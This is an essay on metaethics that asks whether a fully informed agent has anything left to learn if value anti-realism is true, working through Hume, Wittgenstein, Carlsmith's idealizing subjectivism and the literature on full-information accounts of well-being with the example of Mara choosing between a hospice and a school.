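# If There Are No Mind-Independent Values, Does Full Information Leave an Agent Anything to Learn?

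## The question and the positions it involves

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what people mean when they call something good or say that somebody ought to do it, and what, if anything, makes such judgements true. One of its questions is how far information can help people who are unsure what to value. They usually look for more facts, and more facts usually help. Some philosophers, including Joe Carlsmith, have thought that this help must run out, though Carlsmith also has doubts about the idea. On this view, if no truths about value exist apart from people's attitudes, a person who knows every fact has nothing more to learn from the world and simply has to decide.

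Suppose Mara has inherited enough money to build either a hospice or a school in the town where she grew up, but not both. She knows how many people in the town will die over the next fifty years and how much pain the hospice would spare them. She knows which children would attend the school and what they would go on to do. She also knows how she would feel about either choice ten years later. She cares about both the dying and the children, and she is still torn. Is there anything left for her to learn?

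If one of the two projects is better regardless of what Mara or anyone else thinks, she may have missed that fact. If there is no such fact, it is less obvious what she could be missing. So the question about Mara becomes a question about what sort of thing value is.

### Realism and anti-realism

Value realism is the view that some things are valuable, or some acts right, whatever anyone's attitudes are or would be. Value anti-realism is the denial of that view. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, counts as evaluative facts that a thing is good, that an act is wrong, and that somebody has a reason to do something or ought to do it. Evaluative attitudes, as she uses the term, include desires, approval and disapproval, considered judgements about reasons, and the unreflective sense that one thing counts in favour of another. A realist, in Street's sense,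 thinks that at least some of these facts do not depend on any of these attitudes.

Realism leaves open what the value facts are. One realist may think the hospice plainly better, another the school, and a third that the two are exactly level. Kirwin, in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, describes realism as the view that people discover value in the world rather than project it there, but adds that most realists make exceptions for things that matter to a person only because of that person's own projects. A realist could grant that Mara's fondness for her home town gives her a reason that a stranger lacks, and still insist that relieving pain is good whatever Mara thinks. Realists also disagree about what kind of fact a value fact is. In Street's classification, naturalists identify value facts with natural facts, much as water is identical with H2O, while non-naturalists take them to be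 a further kind of fact that causes nothing.

Anti-realists can accept that Mara might be wrong. Street gives the example of a view on which a person's reasons depend on what that person would judge in reflective equilibrium, the state in which particular judgements and general principles fit together after reflection. On that view, Mara could have a reason to fund the hospice even if she does not think so today. But anti-realists deny that any truth about value holds independently of the whole set of attitudes that people have or would have on reflection.

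Authors use these labels differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* defines a realist as someone who thinks that moral claims report facts and that some of those claims are true. It treats independence from human thought as optional. By that standard, many of Street's anti-realists are realists. The narrower definition, which requires independence, suits Mara's case better because the issue there is whether the answer, if one exists, is independent of her attitudes.

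### What "mind-independent" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates mind-independence with a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon regardless of what anyone thinks, and everyone could be wrong about that. It is also a fact that the diamond is worth $1,000, but this fact depends on what people think, because if everyone thought the diamond was worth more, it would be.

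That Mara cares about dying people is a fact in the world. A friend could find it out, and Mara could be mistaken about how much she cares. But it is not independent of her mind, since it is a fact about her mind. Someone can therefore deny that there are mind-independent values and still accept that there are facts for values to depend on.

Realists can accept some kinds of dependence on minds. People design cars, but a parked car goes on existing whatever anyone thinks. The hospice would relieve pain, which is a mental state, and a realist can still say that relieving it is good. In Street's example, realists agree that Hitler's depravity depended on what he valued, but they claim that, given those values, he was depraved regardless of what anyone, including Hitler, thought about it. Street calls this stance-independence, a term borrowed from the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau.

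Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, explains the relevant dependence as grounding. A value fact depends on an attitude if the fact obtains because of the attitude. The classic version of the issue is in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. In Mara's case, the question is whether she has a reason to fund the hospice because her attitudes favour it, or whether her attitudes favour it because she has a reason.

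This test sorts some views oddly, as Berker points out. Preference utilitarians hold that people ought to do whatever best serves everyone's preferences, so for them a good enough survey could settle what Mara ought to do. Preferences are attitudes, so the test classes this view as anti-realist, even though a preference utilitarian might well add that preferences count whatever anyone thinks about it. One fix is to ask what makes preferences settle the matter. If the answer is again attitudes, the view is anti-realist, and if not, it is realist. But on Berker's reading, David Lewis and Bernard Williams don't qualify as anti-realists under this stricter test, even though both tie value and reasons to people's attitudes and Street counts both as anti-realists.

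### Four kinds of anti-realism

Anti-realists all deny that there are mind-independent values, but they agree on little else. They even disagree about what someone is doing when they say "Mara ought to fund the hospice".

**Error theorists** read the sentence as an attempt to describe a fact and hold that no such fact exists. The usual comparison is with an atheist, who thinks that people who say "God loves you" mean it as a truth but that nothing makes it true. On this view, neither the sentence about the hospice nor "Mara ought to fund the school" is true. The standard source is J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), whose first chapter contains the thesis that there are no objective values, although *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes the standard reading. The textbook *Metaethics* (2011) describes error theory as implying that all moral judgements are false.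 That is a little too strong, since an error theorist will want to accept "It is not the case that Mara ought to fund the hospice". Kalf avoids this problem in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory* (2018) by applying the theory only to affirmative judgements.

**Expressivism.** For an expressivist, the sentence expresses an attitude, such as approval or a plan, rather than describing a fact about value. Expressing an attitude is different from reporting one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, a person who boos shows dislike without saying "I dislike this". A. J. Ayer treated "wrong" in roughly this way. Allan Gibbard, the best-known recent expressivist, appeals to plans. On this view, someone who says that Mara ought to fund the hospice expresses, roughly, a plan to fund it if in Mara's position. Gibbard denied in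 1990 that such sentences are true or false, but has since changed position. In conversation with Marshall, in *thinking how to live*, Gibbard accepts only a deflationary notion of truth, on which calling a sentence true amounts to agreeing with it. A person who plans to fund the hospice can then call the sentence true, and a person who plans to fund the school will call it false.

**Subjectivism.** Subjectivists hold that the sentence describes a fact about attitudes. In *From Valuing to Value*, Bramble quotes the philosopher David Sobel's short version: "things have value because we value them". Subjectivists differ over whose attitudes count. Some writers reserve the word "subjectivism" for the view that speakers report their own approval, so that the sentence is true if the speaker approves of Mara's funding the hospice. Others look to the attitudes of the person who has to act. On the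 simplest such view, the sentence is true if Mara favours the hospice over the school. She currently favours neither, so both the sentence and its counterpart about the school are false. Unlike the error theorist, though, this subjectivist thinks that either sentence could become true if Mara's preferences changed.

**Constructivists** hold that truths about what people ought to do come from a procedure of reasoning, or from the standpoint of someone who already values things, and do not exist beforehand. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes a version that Street gave in 2008: a consideration is a reason for a person if the judgement that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. So "Mara ought to fund the hospice" is true if it survives when Mara tests it against everything else she takes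 to be a reason. Guardo calls this a subjectivist view, and constructivism and subjectivism do overlap.

Constructivists disagree about how much follows from the procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Kantians such as Christine Korsgaard argue that anybody who values anything must, to be coherent, value humanity in everyone. Humeans such as Street think the result depends on what a person happens to value at the start, and accept that a perfectly coherent Caligula, bent on maximizing suffering, would have reasons to torture people. Philosophers also disagree about whether constructivism is anti-realist. John Rawls, who brought the term into moral theory, offered it as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism. By Street's definition it is anti-realist, because it makes truths about value depend on what people value or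 would judge.

### Idealizing subjectivism

Many subjectivists base value on the attitudes a person would have after some hypothetical improvement, such as more knowledge, more coherent desires or a more vivid imagination, rather than on the person's current attitudes. Such an improvement is an idealization, and the hypothetical person who results is the ideal self. Idealizing subjectivism, in Carlsmith's formulation, is the view that a thing is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, an idealized version of that person would favour it. "Relative to a person" means that the value gives that person reasons to act, though it may give other people none.

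The words "and because" look like padding, but the definition fails without them. Take two claims:

- V: the hospice is the more valuable project, relative to Mara.
- W: Mara's ideal self would favour the hospice.

"V if and only if W" means only that the two claims are both true or both false. A realist can accept that. Suppose the hospice really is better, whatever anyone thinks, and that ideal Mara, who knows everything, knows this and therefore favours the hospice. Then the two claims match, but W is true because V is. Ideal Mara is like an accurate thermometer, which reads 20 degrees if and only if the room is at 20 degrees but does not heat the room. The idealizing subjectivist reverses the order and says that V is true because W is. On this view, there is no fact about the hospice's value, independent of ideal Mara's attitudes, for her to detect.

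The "because" is compatible with everyone having the same ideal attitudes. Even if everyone's ideal self would favour the hospice, the view would still be idealizing subjectivism, provided that the attitudes explain the value and not the other way round.

### Full information, roughly

Nearly every version of idealizing subjectivism gives the ideal self full information, and the opening description of Mara gave it to her too. Full information is, roughly, knowledge of every fact that could bear on a choice. The notion seems harmless in everyday cases. Someone who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin wants to drink it only because of that mistake, and would stop wanting to if they learned what it was.

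In Mara's case the phrase is harder to define. If realism is true and the hospice is in fact better, that fact bears on her choice as directly as any fact could. Either Mara already knows it, and it is puzzling that she is still torn, or "every relevant fact" meant every fact except that one. For an anti-realist, it is unclear whether Mara's information includes what her own ideal self would favour. It is also unclear whether a person who has read everything about dying in pain, but has never sat with anyone who was, knows all there is to know about it. Much of the disagreement over whether Mara has anything left to learn depends on exactly what "full information" includes.

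## The argument, premise by premise

David Hume gives an example like Mara's in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, the first appendix to the *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A person can help either a brother or a benefactor, and has to work out which has the stronger claim. Hume compares this person with someone studying a triangle. Both have to take in several things and see how they relate, but he thinks the two cases are fundamentally different.

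In geometry, people infer unknown relations from known ones. A student who has measured two angles of a triangle can calculate the third. In moral judgement, on Hume's account, people need to know all the relevant relations before they judge. If one man has killed another and it is unclear who attacked first, they should find out before they blame anybody. Once they know this and everything else that matters, the understanding has "no farther room to operate". They then approve or disapprove, which Hume takes to be a feeling rather than a further conclusion.

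Hume compares two killings. Oedipus killed Laius without knowing that Laius was his father, a mistake of fact that more information would have corrected. Nero made no such mistake, since he knew that Agrippina was his mother when he killed her. Hume thinks people detest what Nero did because they have feelings that flattery and a long career of crime had deadened in him, not because they have noticed a relation that he overlooked.

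A rationalist, someone who thinks that reason discovers right and wrong, could object that the comparison with geometry assumes what it is meant to show. Perhaps the wrongness of the killing is the unknown relation, and reason infers it from the known ones just as the student infers the third angle. Hume answers by asking which relation it could be. Ingratitude involves a contrast between good will and ill will, but so does kindness to an enemy, which people often admire. He adds that a young tree that overtops and destroys its parent stands in all the same relations to it as Nero did to Agrippina, and nobody blames the tree. This second reply is weak, because a rationalist can count Nero's knowledge of what he was doing, which the tree lacks, among the relevant relations. But Hume needs some reply of this kind, because the comparison with geometry shows at most that people must know the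 other facts first, not that wrongness isn't a further fact.

This passage also isn't enough to show that Hume is an anti-realist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy* sets out four main readings of what he thinks a moral judgement is. On one reading it states no fact, but on another it describes what a spectator feels, or would feel from a suitable point of view, so a fact about those feelings can make it true.

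### The omniscient author

Ludwig Wittgenstein used a more extreme example in a 1929 lecture to the Heretics, a Cambridge society. In the printed text, *A Lecture on Ethics* (1965), he first separates relative from absolute uses of words like "good" and "right". A relative judgement of value is a plain statement of fact. For example, "this is the right way to Granchester" means only that a person who wants to get there quickly has to go this way. An absolute judgement applies whatever the person wants. If a bad tennis player says he doesn't want to play any better, we accept his answer, but if a man who has told an outrageous lie says he doesn't want to behave any better, we reply that he ought to want to.

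Wittgenstein then imagines an omniscient person who knows the movements of every body in the world and the state of mind of everyone who ever lived, and who writes it all down in a big book. The book would contain every true proposition, including all relative judgements of value, so Mara could look up which of her two projects would spare people more pain. But it would contain no absolute judgement and nothing that logically implies one. He describes its contents as "facts, facts, and facts but no Ethics". The book would describe a murder in full physical and psychological detail, but the murder would be on the same level as a stone falling. A reader might feel rage at the description, and the book might record other people's rage, but these reactions would only be more facts.

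Wittgenstein also denies that value lies in people's minds. States of mind are in the book too, and as describable facts they are no more good or bad than anything else in it. His conclusion rests on a demanding idea of what absolute value would be. The absolutely right road would be one that everybody, on seeing it, would with logical necessity have to take or be ashamed of not taking. He thinks no state of affairs has such power over people.

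How much this proves depends on the kind of necessity involved, and Hertzberg (2015) questions that part of the lecture in *Wittgenstein's Lecture on Ethics*. Someone might say that a reader of *Lolita* cannot help thinking the protagonist is a moral monster. The remark expresses a moral reaction rather than a prediction about all readers, and it suggests that anyone who doesn't share the reaction is morally obtuse. So a response to the facts may in some sense be necessary even though some people, such as Nero, can know the facts and fail to respond. That possibility is enough to cast doubt on the step from "nobody is logically compelled" to "there is nothing to get wrong".

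### Carlsmith's use of the argument

Carlsmith's version, in section VI of *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), has a narrower purpose. The essay is about idealizing subjectivism, whose defenders have to say which idealization of a person determines what is valuable relative to that person. Some ways of changing people look like improvements and others look like brainwashing. A realist can say that the improvements bring people closer to the truth about value, but an idealizing subjectivist cannot. Carlsmith asks whether any idealization has a special claim regardless of what the person thinks of it, and finds full information the most compelling candidate.

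The obvious reason for choosing full information is that it prevents mistakes about means, such as taking petrol for gin. But most idealizers want to correct more than such mistakes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet has a sadistic desire for a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't have it. She may know exactly how to make the colleague suffer, but her two desires still conflict. Mara also has conflicting desires, though she already knows what the hospice and the school would each do.

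Carlsmith therefore considers a second reason. If anti-realism is true, a person with full information has "everything that the world can give you". They can't justify putting off a decision by saying that there might be more to learn, or that they might be wrong about some independent truth, so the rest is up to them. Carlsmith is sympathetic to this but worries, among other things, that a fully informed self might be too alien to have any authority over the original person, and that the order in which someone learned the facts might affect what they ended up valuing.

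### The five steps

Carlsmith gives the argument in three sentences. Spelled out, it has three premises and two conclusions:

1. A fully informed agent lacks no fact.
2. If value anti-realism is true, there are no facts about value that are independent of people's attitudes.
3. An agent should hesitate to decide only if the agent might learn something or might be wrong about an independent truth.
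4. So, if value anti-realism is true, a fully informed agent has no reason to hesitate.
5. So the rest is up to the agent.

Premise (1) is true by definition, or very nearly. That makes it safe, but it also means that any unclarity in "full information" carries over to the rest of the argument. If the phrase covers less than every fact, an agent could have full information and still have something to learn.

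Premise (2) follows from the definition of value anti-realism, and a subjectivist can accept it while holding that there are facts about what is valuable relative to Mara. The argument works only if her full information includes those facts. Otherwise she could still learn something about value that is consistent with (2).

Most of the substance is in premise (3), which lists two grounds for hesitating and implies that there are no others. Premise (1) removes the first ground, since a person who has all the facts has none left to learn. Premise (2) is meant to remove the second, because if realism were true and "full information" left out facts about value, Mara could know everything else and still be wrong about which project is better.

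Mara might have other grounds for putting off the decision. She might suspect that she hasn't pictured a death without the hospice vividly enough, or be unsure whether what she cares about most deserves that much care. A defender of (3) has to say either that these doubts are really about missing facts or independent truths, or that they give her no reason to wait.

The word "should" also makes premise (3) a claim about what people ought to do, so an anti-realist who asserts it cannot hold that it is true whatever anyone's attitudes are. If Mara simply values sleeping on large decisions, it is hard to see why (3) should override that. The best repair is probably to restrict the premise to hesitating in order to get the answer right. The premise is then close to a truism, because hesitating for that reason makes sense only if there is something to get right. But the restriction also weakens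 the conclusion, since step (4) now denies only that Mara has that kind of reason to hesitate.

Wittgenstein had made a stronger claim related to (3) before the lecture. In remarks 6.5 to 6.52 of the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus*, he writes that doubt can exist only where there is a question, and a question only where there is an answer. He also writes that even when every possible scientific question has an answer, people feel that the problems of life remain untouched. But no question is then left, "and just this is the answer". On this view, a fully informed person who still felt a doubt about how to live would not be doubting anything. Under premise (3), Mara's question does make sense, but she would have no reason to go on looking for the answer.

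Even if all five steps hold, they fall slightly short of what Carlsmith wanted. They show only that a person who already has full information can stop inquiring. An idealizing subjectivist also needs to explain why everyone's ideal self must have full information. Carlsmith raises this as a fairly minor worry, with the example of someone who cares little about the truth and would, given the chance, deliberately lock in comforting falsehoods. The argument gives no reason why this person's ideal self must learn the facts before deciding whether to do so.

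### From nothing to learn to a free decision

Steps (4) and (5) are different claims. Step (4) relies on the nothing-to-learn claim, that a fully informed agent has nothing left to discover that bears on what to value, and so has no reason to hesitate. Step (5), as anti-realists usually mean it, is the free-decision claim, that only the agent's own decision settles what a fully informed agent should value.

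The second claim does not follow from the first. A student who has correctly solved every problem on an exam has nothing more to work out, but the answers are not up to the student. The same can be true under anti-realism. On a simple subjectivism, the better project relative to Mara is whichever serves what she cares about most. Suppose she cares most about the dying and knows it. Then she has nothing to learn, and the hospice is the better project relative to her. She can still decide to build the school, but her decision won't make it the better project.

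There may also be no fact about what she should value. If error theory is right, Mara will still build one thing or the other, but her decision will only end her deliberation, without making either answer correct.

Part of the trouble is that "up to you" can mean two things. It can mean that nobody else will make Mara's choice for her, which is true, but equally true under realism, since someone certain that the hospice is better still has to decide whether to build it. Or it can mean that her choosing the hospice makes it the thing for her to value. The free-decision claim relies on this second meaning, so it needs the further premise that nothing, including her existing attitudes, has already settled the matter and that a decision can settle it. Carlsmith later defends a view of this sort on other grounds and compares it to existentialism.

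Neither of the older authors takes this step. Hume thinks that feeling remains once the facts are known, and he describes blame for cruelty or treachery as something that human beings "unavoidably feel". He also thinks a fully informed person's response can be criticized, since his example of such a person is Nero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume's earlier *Treatise* holds that people correct their feelings by taking up a common point of view, sympathizing with everyone who deals directly with the person they are judging. If that is right, someone could know all the facts and still need to correct a response that came from too partial a position.

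Wittgenstein's conclusion concerns only absolute value. An idealizing subjectivist cares about facts such as what Mara would favour if she knew more. These are facts about a person's psychology, so a book of all true propositions would include them. The example of the omniscient author therefore does not help show that full information leaves open what is valuable relative to Mara. Wittgenstein also does not conclude that people must decide about absolute value for themselves. He thinks attempts to speak of it are nonsense, though he deeply respects the impulse behind them.

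Wittgenstein comes closest to (5) in a conversation of December 1930, recorded in Waismann's *Notes on Talks with Wittgenstein* (1965). He says it was essential that he ended the lecture in the first person, because at that point nothing more can be established and he can only speak for himself. But speaking for oneself is not the same as making something valuable by choosing it. In the same conversation he says that if any sentence expresses what he means, it is "Good is what God orders", because it cuts off every explanation of why the good is good. That is hard to reconcile with the view that what is good is up to each of us.

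### Partial and complete knowledge

In the appendix, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because illness is painful. If someone then asks why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give, because he wants to avoid pain for its own sake. On this view, reason can show people how to get what they want, but it cannot supply their ultimate wants. Carlsmith further concludes that if people's current knowledge cannot tell them what to want for its own sake, or how to settle a conflict between two such wants, complete knowledge cannot do so either.

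That inference from some knowledge to all knowledge is risky, because a whole can show what no part does, as a finished jigsaw shows a picture that no single piece shows. The Humean needs to say that facts are the wrong kind of thing to settle ends, however many a person has. One well-known source for this claim is Hume's remark in the *Treatise* about writers who pass from "is" to "ought" without explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, on the reading that dominated the twentieth century, he means that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from purely factual premises. That would be enough for the corollary, since adding more factual premises would not help. Other interpreters think he means something weaker, for instance that people need feelings to acquire moral ideas but can afterwards infer particular moral conclusions from facts. If a weaker reading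 is right, the corollary needs other support.

If the corollary is true, it supports the nothing-to-learn claim, because no undiscovered fact could settle how Mara should weigh the dying against the children. But it is a problem for the idealizing subjectivist, who introduced full information partly to resolve conflicts like hers. Ideal Mara might know everything and still be torn, in which case she would have no preference that made either project more valuable.

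## What full information would have to include

Premise (1), that a fully informed agent lacks no fact, matters only if someone could be fully informed, or nearly so, and still have a choice to make. A broader definition of full information leaves the agent less to discover, but it also makes it harder to see how Mara, or any improved version of her, could have all of that information.

Five kinds of information could bear on her choice:

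- empirical facts, such as how many people in the town will die in pain over the next fifty years
- logical and mathematical consequences of what she already knows, such as how long her money will last
- what experiences are like, such as dying in pain, or sitting with someone who is
- facts about her own attitudes and dispositions, such as whether she leans towards the school mainly to please a former teacher
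- what she will in fact choose

Mara already has the empirical facts, so what matters is how much of the rest counts.

### What follows from the facts

Suppose Mara has £10 million, earns 3 per cent a year on it after inflation, and would spend £500,000 a year on running the hospice. These figures imply that the money will run out after about 31 years, with nineteen of her fifty years still to go. She could know all three figures without noticing this, and noticing it might well change her mind.

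Thinking can also change what people value for its own sake. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Cindy tries to raise average well-being in the world, but would switch to raising the total if she understood what her view implies. One implication is that adding a person whose life is very good, but slightly below the average, makes the world worse. Cindy can work this out just by thinking. If her information counted as full before she did so, premise (3) would give her a reason to hesitate even though she knew every empirical fact.

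So the argument needs full information to include logical information, and Carlsmith does include it. But there are infinitely many logical truths, and no finite mind could hold them all. Restricting the list to relevant truths helps, but then the argument needs a standard of relevance. For a person with settled aims, a truth is relevant if it affects how to achieve them. Mara's aims conflict, and a truth that would seem decisive to her if she cared most about the dying might seem irrelevant if she cared most about the children.

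An agent who knew every consequence of what she knew would also have much less to do when deciding. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, says that deliberation, understood as figuring out what one should do, is "unnecessary for the deductively omniscient". This fits Carlsmith's argument rather well, since anything a fully informed Mara still had to do would not be calculation.

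### What experiences are like

Subjectivists have good reason to count experience as information. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, uses the example of someone who would love the taste of pineapple. A person who has never tried it may not want it, however much they have read about its chemistry, and seems to be missing something that bears on what is good for them.

The best-known argument that reading is not enough comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Schulman (2017) describes it as a challenge to physicalism, the view that the mind is wholly physical. In Jackson's 1982 story, a scientist called Mary has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about how people see colour. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that if she does learn this, the physical facts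 were not all the facts.

David Lewis replied that she learns no new fact but gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognize red. Similarly, someone who has read everything about balance still learns something when they learn to ride a bicycle, but we would not say that the books had left out a fact.

If Jackson is right, full information has to include more than physics and biology, and some of it may be impossible to write down. If Lewis is right, premise (1) is safe, because the scientist in the room already lacked no fact about colour. But then an agent who lacks no fact may still have something to learn, as the scientist does when she leaves the room. Likewise, Mara could know every fact about dying in pain and still be unable to imagine it. It would be odd to tell her that she had nothing left to learn from the world. Either way, a fully informed agent needs the experiences themselves,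 or whatever abilities they bring, in addition to what she could read in a library.

L. A. Paul argues that people sometimes cannot have full information before they choose. In *Becoming a Vampire*, she points out that nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire without becoming one, so nobody can compare that life with their present one beforehand. Her main real-life example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, is having a first child. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes such experiences as ones that provide knowledge a person could not have gained otherwise and change the person's core preferences.

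Suppose building the hospice would mean running it for twenty years. By the end Mara would know what the work is like, but she would probably also care about different things. People who have done it could tell her that most of them are glad they did. On Paul's view, this would still not tell her what it would be like for her. That is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to become a parent based on how it would feel. It matters less to Mara, who is choosing mainly for the sake of other people and can find out how much pain the hospice would relieve without having worked in one.

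### Could one mind hold it all?

Paul's problem is about what a person can know before choosing, so an ideal self who had already lived every available life might avoid it. Several philosophers have defined a person's good in terms of such a self. Norlin (1995) summarizes their view roughly as the claim that a person's good is what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in intellect and imagination, her situation and the ways her life might go. These theories concern well-being, which is part of what Mara might value, but their ideal self needs the same information as Mara's.

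Sobel (1994) concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. If the ideal self lives the possible lives one after another, each life affects how the next one feels. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who doesn't know what else society has to offer. Not knowing is part of what that life is like, so an ideal self who remembers other lives cannot experience it.

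An obvious repair is to give the ideal self amnesia, so that it forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This solves the problem of contamination, but the ideal self can compare the lives only once the memories are back. By then it knows too much to be in the Amish person's position. It remembers loving that life, but it also remembers finding such a life stifling when it was the jazz musician. Sobel's underlying complaint, as Murphy (1999) quotes it, is that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

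Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a similar point about character, which Norlin explains by contrast with choosing ice cream. Someone can compare licorice with peach because their tastes will be the same whichever they eat. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because the choice is partly about which sensibilities to have. A normal person has to be sympathetic to appreciate the first life fully and obtuse to appreciate the second. A judge who could do both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

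Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such a judge is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. Ordinary life gives his reply some support. People who have lost their faith can often say what was good about having it, and people who grew up poor and became rich can compare the two. They do so from memory, imperfectly, and from their present standpoint. That seems good enough for most purposes, but it is not the full information that Carlsmith's argument needs.

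Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that full information would take many lifetimes to acquire, and that a human being who had it would have to break the laws of human psychology. It is therefore unclear what it means to ask what Mara would want in that condition. A theory could instead require only the information available to the science of her day. Loeb finds this implausible too, because a person's good would then depend on when she happened to live. Even if nobody in 1700 knew that a common medicine was poisonous, it was still bad for the people who took it.

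A defender might answer that full information is a limit, like a frictionless plane. No real plane is frictionless, but the less friction a plane has, the more it behaves like one, so the ideal is still useful. This is a good answer if Mara's preferences settle as she learns more. But if each new batch of information can reverse them, they have no limit to approach, and what she wants after a thousand years of study is no better a guide than what she wants after five hundred.

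### The same facts, presented differently

Even if one mind could hold all the facts, it would have to hold them in some form, such as sentences, pictures, diagrams or numbers. Different accurate presentations of the same fact can produce different desires. Velleman (1988) raises this problem for the philosopher Richard Brandt, who defined rational desires as those that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information.

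For example, Mara could read a table showing how many nights of severe pain the hospice would prevent. She could also watch a film of one man on one of those nights. Both could be accurate. If the table leaves her undecided and the film makes her choose the hospice, which response is that of a fully informed person? Brandt's requirement of vividness favours the film, but somebody could make an equally vivid film about a child learning to read.

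Showing Mara everything in every form doesn't obviously help, because she would still see some things before others and for longer than others. Giving each fact equal time would also be a choice about emphasis. A defender could say that the right presentation is the one Mara would trust by her own standards. That may be the best available answer, but it concedes that the facts alone don't determine how she would respond to them.

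This objection does not refute premise (1), because a new presentation need not contain a new fact. It challenges the idealizers' hope that full information will yield a single response that deserves authority because the information is complete. If Mara would have responded differently to the same facts in another form, the completeness of her information did not produce her answer.

### Settling for less information

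The most promising reply to Sobel and Rosati is to require less information. Murphy suggests that a theory with a more modest information condition might escape their criticisms. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments leave room for a view that requires a person to know only as much as she is capable of knowing, and that Rosati might accept such an account. Rosati writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and has the information available to her.

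This is a sensible way to defend a theory of well-being, but it does not work for Carlsmith's argument. An agent in ordinary optimal conditions still has things to learn, so she cannot say that the world has given her everything. Substituting "everything she is capable of knowing" does not solve the problem, since Mara might know everything she can and still be ignorant of something that would change her mind. She would have no reason to keep looking, but only because she could not learn what she was missing.

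Other defenders treat the ideal self as an adviser rather than a model to imitate. On the philosopher Peter Railton's theory, what matters is what a fully informed version of Mara would want the actual Mara to want, not what the informed version would want for itself. This is a clear improvement, because Mara may have a use for a library even if someone who already knows everything does not. But the adviser needs just as much information as the model did, so the change doesn't show that one mind could hold it all. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the adviser cannot reasonably want Mara to have a desire that would be irrational for her. What it can reasonably want for her therefore depends on what it could reliably convey to her.

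Rosati doubts that Mara would have to care about the advice anyway. To understand what tactless honesty does to a person's friends, an adviser has to empathize with them, but the tactless person may lack that empathy. She may be unmoved by what the adviser wants for her, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. Beaulieu (1997) answers a related part of Rosati's case by counting personal ideals among a person's motivations. If the tactless person wishes she were kinder, she already aspires to the adviser's empathy. This reply works for her but not for someone content to be tactless.

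### Galaxy Joe

Carlsmith worries that people picture fully informed selves as far too ordinary. Someone who imagines a fully informed Mara probably imagines her after a lot of reading and travel. But knowing everything would take a mind that could remember and represent vastly more than any human can. Carlsmith illustrates this with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a computationally optimal brain the size of a galaxy.

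Galaxy Joe shows the original Joe his ideal world, which is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines. The machines are computing something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe cannot explain why this is good. He says it is a bit like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and admits it probably isn't conscious. The original Joe can create either this world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. When he leans towards the puppies, galaxy Joe gravely tells him this would be a terrible mistake.

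An idealizing subjectivist cannot check galaxy Joe's verdict against an independent truth about value. By hypothesis, Joe would agree with the verdict if he became galaxy Joe, but he would also agree with a brainwasher after being brainwashed. So even if galaxy Joe has nothing left to learn, that does not on its own give Joe a reason to do what galaxy Joe says.

Loeb's account of why full-information theories are attractive helps to explain the difficulty. They appeal to the idea that a person's good must connect with what moves that person, since otherwise there would be no reason to take an interest in it. They also appeal to the idea that people choose better when they know more. A little more information usually makes a person wiser while leaving their motives recognizable, so ordinary cases fit both ideas. But the information that makes galaxy Joe an authority on the facts also makes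 his motives unrecognizable.

Carlsmith also asks what an ant, or even a rock, would value if it had full information. Someone could start with an ant and build a godlike mind from it, but it would be strange to treat that mind's preferences as what the ant really valued. Nor does it seem right to decide whether to put down a sick dog by asking what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith asks what makes the human case different if these exercises are silly.

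At least one difference is that people already treat better-informed versions of themselves as having some authority. Mara reads reports about the hospice because she expects to choose better afterwards, and if she learned that she had misread one, she would want to correct her choice. An ant has no such practice, and a rock has no attitudes at all. But the practice supports only improvements that Mara can recognize as improvements. It gives her a reason to listen to a version of herself who has spent a year working with the dying, but very little reason to listen to a being whose concepts she could never understand. Carlsmith's argument is about someone much closer to that being than to the Mara who spent a year with the dying.

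### Knowing one's own mind and one's own choice

Facts about Mara's attitudes belong in full information because she can be wrong about them. Carlsmith's example is Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would drop it if she knew that her passion came from wanting to impress a friend. Similarly, Mara might lose interest in the school if she learned that she really wanted her old teacher's approval. If her information left this out, she would still have something to learn, and she could learn it without finding out anything more about the town.

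Some facts about her attitudes are harder to include. Ideal Mara knows everything, so she must know which project she herself favours. But she is supposed to favour it because of what she knows, which is circular. The same problem arises if her information includes what she is about to choose.

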